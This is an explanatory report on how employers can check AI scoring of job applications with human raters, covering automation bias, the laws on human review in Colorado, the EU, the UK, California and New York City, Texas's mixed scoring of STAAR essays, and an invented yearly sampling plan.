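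Explaining the model's score doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong advice. In the research that Wilson and colleagues review, some studies found that explanations made people less likely to follow it, but the effect depended on the type of explanation and was larger for difficult tasks. Gaudeul and colleagues showed participants the AI's grade for each characteristic, so those with the discriminatory AI could see that applicants lost marks for being women. Even with these explanations and an explicit warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Every participant with AI saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have deferred more without them.

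The evidence for training against bias is even weaker. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants who took an implicit association test before screening were about 13 percentage points more likely to make choices that went against racial stereotypes. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone links, for example, race with social status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) therefore suggests that companies could include such tests in training. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the test shifted people's choices in general without making them measurably less likely to follow the AI.

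### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Employers can easily count how often reviewers overrule the model, but a low rate can mean either that the model is good or that nobody is checking it. In this invented example, two employers have the same override rate of 3%.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Accurate model, attentive reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 40 | 200 |
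| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 28 | 20 |
| Overrides that spoil a right decision | 2 | 10 |
| Errors that remain | 14 | 190 |

A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean careful oversight either. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overrode the 85%-accurate AI about a quarter of the time, and about 70% of those overrides were wrong.

The override rate is more useful if the employer compares it with how often blind raters disagree with the model. At the invented employer, a blind rater and the model would reach different decisions on about 1,740 of the 10,000 applicants, or 17%. If reviewers who could see the model's verdict overrode only 3% of its decisions, seeing the verdict would have removed most of the disagreement. About 65 randomly chosen applicants rated blind and another 65 reviewed with the verdict in view are enough to tell 17% from 3%.

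That comparison shows how much reviewers defer to the model, but not whether deferring does harm, because many of the blind raters' disagreements with the model are mistakes. To find out whether overrides help, the employer needs fresh blind scores for the applicants whose results reviewers changed and for a random sample of those whose results they left alone. Rescoring 100 overrides takes 33 hours and shows how often a new rater agrees with the reviewer rather than the model, to within about 10 percentage points. The sample of unchanged results is just as necessary, because any errors the reviewers missed are among them.

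## What does the law require of human review?

Most of the main laws on automated hiring in Colorado, California, New York City, the EU and the UK focus on whether a person took a real part in the decision about an individual applicant. None of them sets a percentage of applicants that people must score, and none expressly requires an employer to compare its model with human scores.

Human review of a decision means that someone with the power to change it looks at one applicant's case. This differs from an audit, which involves scoring a sample of applicants to find out how well the model works overall. An employer that runs an excellent audit can still be required to provide human review for applicants whom no person has seen.

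| Law | Does human involvement take a process out of the rules? | What must a reviewer be able to do? | Must anyone check the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 act | Only if the score did not materially influence the decision | Consider the primary evidence, override the decision and not default to the score | No, but vendors must supply monitoring instructions |
| California privacy rules | Yes, if a person analyses the score with other information and can change the decision | Overturn the decision on appeal | No, but an exception for hiring depends on the model working |
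| California civil rights rules | No | Not specified | No, but bias testing counts as evidence |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Change the decision | No fixed check |
| EU AI Act | No | Understand the system, watch for deference and override it | The employer must monitor it as the vendor instructs |
| UK data protection law | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Reconsider the decision | No fixed check |
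| New York City | Yes, if other factors count for at least as much as the score | Not specified | A yearly comparison of groups, without human scores |
| US Uniform Guidelines | No | Not specified | Validity evidence must be current if there is adverse impact |

### Colorado's presumption that a visible score mattered

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes that the new act omits the earlier one's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. Those were the parts most likely to have made an employer audit its model. The new act focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for a human review.

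Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision, including one about employment. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The act does not cover a tool that only summarises applications for a human reader.

An employer might argue that its recruiter saw the score but ignored it. The rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make this harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. The rules presume that a score influenced the decision if it concerns the applicant and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut the presumption, an employer can offer evidence that:

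- the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the score
- that person had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- that person had the authority and the expertise to conduct their own review
- the employer has made a decision that was inconsistent with the system's output.

Under the rules, the presumption applies even to a hiring manager who reviews work samples and interviews every candidate, if the manager also sees each candidate's AI score while deciding. That manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

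The presumption is reasonable because, in the experiments on deference, even people who thought poorly of a recommendation tended to follow it. The last kind of evidence is weak, however. Reviewers can overrule a model often and be wrong most of the time, and an employer that wanted to look independent could encourage overrides for their own sake. A better record of the rater's independent judgment is a timestamped blind score, entered before anyone saw the model's.

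The act can still cover a process that uses blind scoring. If the employer's software averages the blind score with the model score, as the previous section recommended, the model still affects the result. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, illustrated what an employer should disclose with a nearly identical case, in which an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. An employer can honestly rebut the presumption only if the score made little difference, in which case it also saved little labour.

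### What a rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for

An employer covered by the act must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a system, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language, and to explain how to ask for more information or a human review. The August draft would also have required the employer to disclose the applicant's score if the score was a principal reason for the rejection, in which case the applicant in the first section would have learned about her 3.2.

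She could not demand a higher score. The act lets applicants correct inaccurate personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores. Her remedy for a score that is simply too low is "meaningful human review", which the act defines in some detail. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, which here means her answers
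- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have access to enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

According to Staney, an employer has 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to complete the review, and AI "may not assist" in it. A reviewer can meet the last two conditions by scoring the answers before looking at the explanation of the model score. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft also required the reviewer to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, and not that person's subordinate.

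The employer must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline. Machine scoring saves money because nobody reads most applications, so an employer with many applicants has an interest in interpreting the exception broadly.

The act is less useful for audits. Vendors must give employers instructions for monitoring the system and tell them about updates likely to affect its performance. The August draft distinguished two kinds of monitoring that these instructions might cover: analysing aggregate data about the system, and examining the output behind a specific decision. But the act does not specify how many cases to examine. The update notices may be more useful, because employers can increase human scoring after each change. For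 at least three years, employers must keep the records needed to show compliance, which may include version numbers and logs of changes.

### Objections to the Colorado rules, and the xAI lawsuit

Business groups mainly object that the rules are too broad and leave too little time to comply. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, argued that the act's threshold is much lower than California's, where a system must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state should narrow the presumption to match the act. The Chamber also wanted the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules are published. At the October hearing, business groups also complained that the rules could conflict with existing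 laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The complaint about time is stronger than the one about breadth. The attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that such a statement isn't binding. But the act lists scoring as a way to affect a decision. The presumption mainly determines who has to produce the evidence, and only the employer knows what its recruiters looked at and for how long.

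Civil-society groups wanted stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued for them in comments submitted with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what human reviewers had considered. Such records would also show whether a reviewer had done more than sign off on the decision.

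Staney reports that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final as of 3 December 2026, and a lawsuit was holding up enforcement. In April 2026, xAI sued over the 2024 law. The attorney general agreed on 27 April to hold off enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The legislature then replaced the law, but *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described enforcement as suspended. Staney reports that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

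Despite the hold, an employer's duties are unchanged and still begin on 1 January. But its legal exposure is limited because only the attorney general can enforce the act, employers have 60 days to correct a violation, and the act gives applicants no new right to sue.

### The EU and the UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can make such decisions only if the applicant explicitly consents, a law specifically authorizes them, or they are necessary for a contract. If the employer relies on consent or a contract, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

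European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that a decision still falls under Article 22 if human involvement is only token. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The same guidance accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated first sift, because people could not practically read them all. The contract exception could then cover the sift, but the applicants it rejects would keep their right to human intervention.

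In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The same reasoning probably applies to a vendor that scores applicants for an employer. If the employer nearly always follows the vendor's score, Article 22 may cover the score even if a recruiter formally approves each decision.

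The EU's AI Act treats systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, even if humans are involved. It exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, but not systems that profile people, and scoring applicants' abilities is a form of profiling.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override a result. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These provisions are about overseeing the system, so they do not require a person to read every application. The act requires two people to confirm certain results separately only for remote biometric identification, where a system recognises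 people at a distance.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring an audit. Vendors must state how accurate their systems are and monitor them after sale, and employers must use and monitor them according to the vendor's instructions. If those instructions include having people score 5% of applicants, the employer has to take that figure seriously even though the act contains no percentage. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, these duties start for hiring systems on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

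The UK has moved away from the EU's general restriction on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and an employer judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Employers can let a model reject applicants without such involvement, with tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But they must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention, so someone must be available to reconsider it.

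### California and New York City

California has two sets of rules. Its privacy regulations cover systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, and their duties for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the regulations' three-part test for human involvement, under which a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If a recruiter does all this, the regulations don't cover the decision, even if the score influenced it. Colorado's law would probably still cover the same decision.

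When the rules apply, a business must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it. In hiring, the business does not have to offer either if it uses the system solely to assess people's ability to perform and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

This gives an employer a strong reason to validate its model, because it can hardly claim the exception without evidence that the model works. Evidence of predictive validity would fit the exception better than agreement with human scores, but few employers have enough hires to produce it themselves. The privacy rules also leave out many small employers, because they apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or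 sharing such information.

California's civil rights regulations have no such thresholds for revenue or data. Since October 2025, they have applied state employment discrimination law to systems that make hiring decisions or help people make them, so having a human reviewer does not exempt a system. The regulations do not require bias testing, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. Ignoring a gap between groups could therefore weaken an employer's defense even if it tested for bias.

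New York City requires an independent bias audit no more than a year before an employer uses a covered tool. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, weights the score more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. This definition leaves out many processes that combine human and machine scores. If two raters and a model each contributed a third of the total, as in the layout Campion and colleagues studied, the model would fall outside the law.

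The audit compares groups' results and needs no human scores. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median (the middle score) and divides it by the highest share for any group. Comparing groups at the median can understate bias at the employer's cut-off. Suppose the invented employer's model underrates a group by 0.2 points, although the group's answers are as good as everyone else's. About 40% of the group would score above the median, compared with 50% of other applicants, a ratio of about 0.80. At the employer's cut-off, about 14% of the group would pass, compared with 20% of other applicants, a ratio of about 0.68.

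### Federal law and the Workday case

US federal law gives applicants no general right to human review of a hiring decision. But if a selection method has an adverse impact, the employer must show that the method is job related and consistent with business necessity. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, best known for the four-fifths rule, explain what evidence of validity the federal agencies expect.

The guidelines set no fixed time after which a validity study is outdated. They say there are "no absolutes" and tell employers to consider changes in the job and the labour market. A new version of a model is a good reason to treat an old study as outdated, though the guidelines were written decades before such updates existed. The guidelines do ask employers to check for adverse impact at least once a year, for every group that makes up at least 2% of the relevant workforce.

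Federal agencies now do little to enforce any of this. In April 2025 the president ordered them to give adverse impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending complaints that were based only on adverse impact, and in December 2026 it voted to withdraw the guidelines. But only Congress can change the statute behind the guidelines, and applicants can still sue.

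In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer had turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, and that speed was among the facts that made it plausible that the screening was automated. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

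In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had said in a court filing that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but the two rulings show that a vendor may face a claim as well as the employer, and that applicants can bring one without help from a federal agency.

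### Applicants whom no person sees

The hypothetical employer rejects 8,000 applicants a year by model score alone. Its random 5% audit sample includes about 400 of them, so no person sees the other 7,600. Under the European, UK and Californian tests, each of those 7,600 rejections is an automated decision. Carefully reviewing the 2,000 applicants who pass does not change this, because the reviewer has no part in rejecting the others.

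Hiding the scores from recruiters would not take these rejections outside Colorado's act either. When an employer rejects everyone below a cut-off, the score decides the outcome, which meets the act's own definition. The presumption that Staney quotes is therefore hardly needed here. It concerns scores that the employer reviewed, though an earlier draft also covered scores used to screen what the decision-maker saw, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

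The audit cannot replace reviews of these applicants, because it could estimate how many were falsely rejected but not which ones. At the invented employer's true rate of false rejection, 8.7%, that number would be about 665 of the 7,600. Having someone read all 8,000 rejected applications would take 2,667 hours and use up most of the labour that the model saves. If applicants had a right to review on request and 5% of those rejected used it, the 400 reviews would take about 133 hours.

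Those reviews would correct only some of the errors. If the 400 people who asked were typical of rejected applicants, about 35 of them would be false rejections. A single reviewer would put about 44 of the 400 above the cut-off, but only about 22 of those 44 would be false rejections.

Applicants who ask for human review will differ from those who don't. They may be more confident, better informed about their rights, or more certain that they answered well. The employer therefore can't learn much about the other applicants from the share who succeed, and it should exclude the human scores from these reviews when it estimates the false rejection rate.

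For the 400 rejected applicants in the audit sample, the human score can also count as the review if the rater scores blind, meets the legal conditions for a reviewer and has the authority to stop the rejection. A person would then have taken a real part in those decisions. The employer would still need to offer a review to the other 7,600 rejected applicants wherever the law gives them that right.

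## How much do organisations score by hand, and how should an employer divide its human scoring?

Texas has people score about 28% of the written answers in its school reading tests, and New Hampshire has usually had people score 15% to 25% of its essays. No employer seems to have published a comparable figure. For the invented employer, 782 human scores a year are enough for the routine checks on the model, and scoring applicants near the cut-off is a good use of another 1,000. Together they take about 18% of the time needed to score everyone once.

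### Mixed scoring in Texas

Texas redesigned its annual school tests, called STAAR, in 2023. The new version has six to seven times as many questions that require written answers, and in December 2023 the state began using both software and people to score those answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires people to score at least 25% of the answers in English and all the answers in Spanish.

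The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) covers 9.69 million answers to 24 questions. The software scored every answer, and people also scored 28% of them.

| Why a person scored the answer | Share of all answers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9.6% | Monitoring and retraining the software |
| The software had low confidence in its score | 16.4% | Getting that answer's score right |
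| Unusual vocabulary, wording or scores | 2.3% | Getting that answer's score right |

Raters do not see the software's score, and the human score is final. A second rater reads a quarter of the short answers and all of the essays. A few days after the test closed, the testing company Cambium retrained the software on the human scores that had come back from the random sample, then rescored the answers to produce final results.

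The low-confidence rule seems to work, because the software and the raters agreed poorly on the answers it flagged. They agreed very closely on answers with unfamiliar vocabulary, so the agency may stop sending those to raters.

Some essays had no chance of a human score because the software automatically gives certain kinds a zero, including essays of eight words or fewer and essays that mostly copy the passage. These rules covered about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of those in third grade. An employer with a similar rule should still include such answers in its audit sample.

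The agency reports that every question met its standards on the full random sample, but that sample included answers used to train the software. On one tenth-grade question, two raters gave the same score 84.1% of the time, while the software and raters gave the same score on only 77.0% of 1,919 answers held back from training. That drop of 7.1 percentage points exceeds the agency's limit of 5.25. On the full sample of 45,037 answers, about 11,000 of which the software had trained on, the drop was 4.6 points, within the limit.

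### Savings and disputes

The Austin Chronicle reports that the agency saved a net total of about $9.8 million from 2023 to 2024, when it hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers than the roughly 15,000 it had hired the year before. The Texas Tribune (2024) gives lower figures, a drop from about 6,000 scorers to fewer than 2,000. By either count, the agency cut about two-thirds of the temporary jobs.

Several school districts challenged the scoring in a 2024 lawsuit, and a court ruled for the state in July 2025. Districts can ask for human rescoring, which cannot lower a score and costs $50 per request unless the score rises. The figures below come from Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) and Arlington ISD (2026).

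| Rescoring requests | Number | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | over 4,600 | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas third grade, 2025 | about 450 | 85% |
| All of Texas, 2025 (by July) | about 21,600 | 28% |
| Arlington, 2026 | 3,268 | 22% |

Most of these rates are weak evidence about whether the software is too strict. In the 2024 results, the software and the raters gave exactly the same score on each of the two parts of an essay 48% to 63% of the time. If the raters' score was the higher one in half of the disagreements, a person would raise the score on a given part for 19% to 26% of randomly chosen essays. It is therefore unremarkable that 22% or 28% of scores rose, especially as districts pick the tests most likely to gain.

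Ordinary disagreement can't explain the third-grade results, however. Scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted across the state, and in Dallas nearly 40% of cases gained at least four points out of ten. The automatic zero for copied text is one possible cause, since automatic zeros were most common in third grade in 2024, but that is a guess. A fair test would compare how often scores rise when the software gave the first score with how often they rise when a person did.

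Small changes in scores can matter a great deal near a cut-off. At one Dallas high school, rescoring raised the scores on 22 of 59 tests, and seven of those students went from failing to passing. A 2025 Texas law requires free automatic rescoring when one more point on the writing portion would lift a student to the next performance level. The requirement starts in 2027–28, but the Texas Education Agency began this rescoring in December 2025, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

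This rule raises the scores of some students whom the first scoring underrated, but also of some who were lucky the second time. Nobody rescores the students just above the line. An employer with a fixed number of places has to check applicants on both sides of its cut-off.

### New Hampshire, the GRE and the TOEFL

Cambium also runs New Hampshire's tests. People there scored the 15% to 25% of essays that were unusual or were referred to them for other reasons (Gibson, 2024, *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*). In 2024 the state temporarily returned to human scoring for the first time in at least five years.

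ETS, which runs the GRE (a test for graduate school) and the TOEFL (a test of English), publishes less about its human scoring. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe an arrangement for GRE essays in which one person's score stood unless the software's differed too much, in which case a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for counting the software's score towards the result.

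*Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, published by ETS, now describes the software's score as part of the essay scoring and says that analysts and content experts review every essay. But the analysts use software that detects similar essays, so part of this review is a search for copying. The document doesn't say how many essays people score.

Since January 2026, software has scored the TOEFL's speaking and writing answers, and ETS uses human ratings to train and oversee it, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026). A person and a machine used to score every answer, according to TOEFL Resources, a website about the test. It quotes ETS as saying that people now "review a sample", but ETS doesn't give the sample's size in either place.

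ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives no standard share to score by hand. It does not recommend one method for all tests, and it states that there is generally no single acceptable threshold for accuracy. The right standard depends on how an organisation uses the scores and on the harm that errors could do. The organisation should justify its standard and check results for relevant groups.

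### Why an employer can't copy these percentages

Texas scores a tenth of the answers by hand, which gives it 30,000 to 47,000 human scores for each question. The state uses them to retrain the software and to compare groups of students on every question. An employer that scored 10% of its 300 applicants by hand would have 30 human scores, which is too few for almost any purpose.

The timing also differs. Texas students took the 2024 tests within two weeks, so the state could find a fault, retrain the software and rescore everyone before the results counted. The invented employer makes decisions every week and may have filled the jobs by the time it finds a fault. A fellowship programme with one annual deadline is closer to Texas because it can hold all its decisions until people have scored the audit sample.

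The scores are also used differently. A written answer is one part of a STAAR result, alongside multiple-choice questions, whereas the invented employer rejects people on the model's score alone. Raising one applicant's score usually hurts another applicant's chances, but a student's higher score doesn't harm other students. Texas schools can see and challenge results, while a rejected applicant often never learns the score.

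Employers, public bodies and fellowship programmes do not seem to publish how many applications people score once a model is in use. The nearest figure comes from Jobindex, where recruiters checked the AI's list for 63% of jobs, but that doesn't show how many candidates they scored. An employer therefore has to work out how many applications to score by hand, based on what it wants to detect.

### A yearly plan for the invented employer

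| Human scoring | Applicants a year | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of everyone | 500 | 167 | Agreement, average scoring gap and drift |
| Extra rejected applicants | 56 | 19 | Rate of false rejections |
| Extra applicants from the group that makes up 5% of the pool | 226 | 75 | Bias against the group |
| All checks on the model | 782 | 261 | |
| Applicants nearest the cut-off | 1,000 | 333 | Better decisions |
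| Total | 1,782 | 594 | |

The extra applicants raise the number of rejected applicants scored from about 400 to 456, and the number scored from the small group from 25 to 251. The 56 extra rejected applicants are the easiest to drop, because they narrow the margin of error on a 5% false rejection rate by only 0.1 percentage points, from 2.1 to 2.0.

The group's 251 scores exceed the minimum of 171 worked out earlier, which raises the chance of detecting a 0.2-point underrating from 80% to about 90%. An employer content with 80% could stop at 171 scores and save 27 hours.

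Raters should score all of these applications blind and in one mixed pile. The analyst then weights the 782 scores so that they represent the whole pool.

| Applicants | In the pool | Human scores | Applicants each score represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the small group | 500 | 251 | 2 |
| Others whom the model rejects | 7,575 | 435 | 17.4 |
| Others whom the model advances | 1,925 | 96 | 20 |

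If people also score the 1,000 applicants nearest the cut-off, the analyst moves those applicants from the other rows into a separate row, gives each a weight of one, and recalculates the other rows' weights. About 75 applicants would fall into both parts of the plan, and scoring them only once would save about 25 hours.

If a high human score can reverse a rejection, members of the small group would get second chances far more often than everyone else, which could itself be unequal treatment. The employer should therefore use the extra 226 scores only to test and repair the model. Scores from the random sample should count towards decisions, because every applicant has the same chance of being included in it.

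### The value of scoring borderline applicants

Scoring the 1,000 borderline applicants takes more than half of the hours, so the employer should know how much it improves selection. Suppose raters score the 500 applicants just above the cut-off and the 500 just below, and the 500 with the highest human scores advance. If scores follow a bell curve, perfectly reliable scoring would advance about 394 of the 1,000. The model alone would advance about 220 of those 394, and the raters would advance about 320.

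False rejections across the whole pool would fall from about 700 a year to about 600. One rater reading all 10,000 applications would falsely reject about 570. The plan is therefore nearly as accurate as a single human reader and takes less than a fifth of the time.

Avoiding each false rejection takes about 3.3 hours of human scoring, which costs $233 at the federal employer's rate of $70 an hour. Scoring the next 1,000 applicants by hand, who are slightly further from the cut-off, would avoid only about 65 more false rejections, at roughly $360 each. How many applicants to score by hand depends on what a correct decision is worth to the employer, which can use the first year's human scores to check whether the gain is as large as these assumptions imply.

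### Spreading the work over the year

In an ordinary week, raters spend about 12 hours scoring ten randomly chosen applicants, plus about five from the extra groups and the 20 nearest the cut-off. Only the ten random scores go into the CUSUM chart used to detect drift, because a change in the number of borderline or group cases would otherwise look like a change in the model.

The employer also needs some hours in reserve:

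- Second ratings for about 50 rejected applicants whom a rater puts above the cut-off, and for 50 whom the rater doesn't, take 33 hours.
- Investigating one alarm takes about 40 hours.
- Scoring 126 applicants in the week after a vendor update takes 42 hours.

With one alarm and one update, the year's total rises to about 709 hours, or 21% of scoring everyone once.

Frequent updates weaken the plan more than they lengthen it. If the vendor releases a new version every month, a year's 251 scores from the small group are split across twelve versions, so a fault in one of them would be hard to detect. An employer should ask the vendor to keep each version in place for a whole hiring season if possible.

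### When to add human scoring, and when to stop the model

The Texas agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring if the software does not match human scores closely enough, then has the software reprogrammed and rescores all the affected answers. An employer should set its own limits for disagreement between software and human scores before it sees any results, because it will be tempted to excuse a bad result when a halt is expensive.

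| Result at the invented employer | Response |
|---|---|
| Truncated answers, garbled transcripts, or a weekly average model score more than 0.17 points from normal | Hold that week's rejections until someone finds the cause |
| An alarm on the CUSUM chart | Raters score 126 recent applicants at once, and re-score old answers to check themselves |
| A 0.2-point shift that the re-scoring traces to the model | Correct the model, re-run it on everyone since the shift began, and have people read the applications that cross the cut-off |
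| A correlation of 0.65 or lower in the year's 500 random scores | People score everyone until a repaired model passes a new validation |
| An average scoring gap more than 0.12 points higher for the small group than for others | The same, for all applicants and not only the group |

The limits allow for sampling error. With 500 scores, the measured correlation would be 0.65 or less only about 2% of the time if the true correlation were still 0.70, but about 97% of the time if it had fallen to 0.60. A limit of 0.69 would stop a sound model in more than a third of years.

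If an employer halts the model, people must score every applicant, which takes 67 hours a week, more than five times the usual 12. An employer with only enough raters for the usual load will have to delay decisions or keep using a model it knows is faulty. It should arrange in advance for extra trained raters, such as managers who scored applications before the employer adopted the model.

### The effect of pool size

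Because a check needs nearly as many human scores in a small pool as in a large one, small employers save much less. For a pool of N applicants, the number that gives the same precision as 500 scores from an unlimited pool is:

n = 500 / (1 + 500/N)

| Applicants | Human scores | Share of the pool | Hours to score the sample | Hours to score everyone | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 188 | 63% | 63 | 100 | 37 |
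| 1,000 | 333 | 33% | 111 | 333 | 222 |
| 10,000 | 476 | 4.8% | 159 | 3,333 | 3,175 |
| 100,000 | 498 | 0.5% | 166 | 33,333 | 33,167 |

An employer with a small pool needs slightly fewer human scores, but only for questions about this year's applicants. To learn how the model will do next year, it needs the full 500, whatever the size of the pool.

Even the 37 hours in the first row are too optimistic, because they leave out validation. An employer that prompts a language model needs about 500 human scores to validate it and 100 second ratings, and together these take 200 hours. The yearly checks add 261 hours, for a total of 461, in which people could score 1,383 applicants. With fewer than roughly 1,400 applicants, the model would therefore take more rater time in its first year than it saved, unless the employer accepted weaker checks.

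An employer with 300 applicants should have people score them all. It can still use a model to check the human scores, as ETS once did with its software for the GRE. Having a second rater read every application on which the model and the first rater differ by more than a point would add about 63 readings, or 21 hours. A bad model would waste some of those hours, but it couldn't reject anyone.

### Reducing and pooling human scores

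After a year or two of good results, an employer can cut the parts of the plan that rarely change a score. For example, it could drop a rule like Texas's for unfamiliar vocabulary, because raters there hardly ever disagreed with the software on those answers. It can also collect fewer extra scores from the small group if the model, questions and rubric have stayed the same, since earlier years' scores still count.

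An employer that reduces its human scoring should cut the random sample last. Halving the sample to five scores a week would save 83 hours a year, but collecting the 126 scores needed to detect a 0.2-point shift would take 25 weeks instead of 13. Texas has not cut its share of human scoring much. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune still reported that people were reviewing at least a quarter of the scores.

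Small employers that use the same version of a vendor's model, with the same questions and rubric, could pool their human scores. Five employers with 100 scores each would have 500, enough to notice that an update had shifted everyone's scores. Their raters should first score some of the same answers, because otherwise the model would appear to score too high at an employer with a strict rater.

Pooling is riskier for faults that vary between employers, as the pymetrics study found when its pooled figures hid adverse impact at particular positions. The usual compromise is to average an employer's own result with the pooled one, giving its own result this weight:

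weight = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true average gaps across employers, σ is the standard deviation of the scoring gap, and n is the number of human scores the employer has. If τ is 0.1 and the employer has 100 scores, its own result gets 61% of the weight. The margin of error falls from 0.16 points to about 0.12, if the employer resembles the others. The same method works across jobs within one company.

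### Who pays for a false rejection?

In Texas, school districts take the financial risk of challenging a score. Arlington paid more than $200,000 for human rescoring, according to The Dallas Express. A Dallas principal told reporters that the mostly low-income parents at his school were unlikely to risk $50 on a rescore. Even a modest fee therefore steers human rescoring towards people who have money or the support of an active school district.

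In hiring, scoring errors mostly harm the applicant, who loses a chance at the job and usually can't tell that there was an error. The employer loses less, because with 10,000 applicants it can nearly always find someone almost as good. It also keeps the savings, which under the plan are about 2,740 hours or $190,000 a year before software costs. An employer that considers only its own losses will probably check too little.

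Employers should therefore pay for human review and not wait for applicants to ask. A free review on request still favours confident people, whereas scoring borderline applicants by hand covers everyone near the cut-off. After a confirmed fault, the employer should also contact the applicants the faulty model rejected and offer them a place at the next stage, or in the next hiring round if the jobs have been filled. Its contract can require the vendor to pay for that work if an unannounced update caused the fault.
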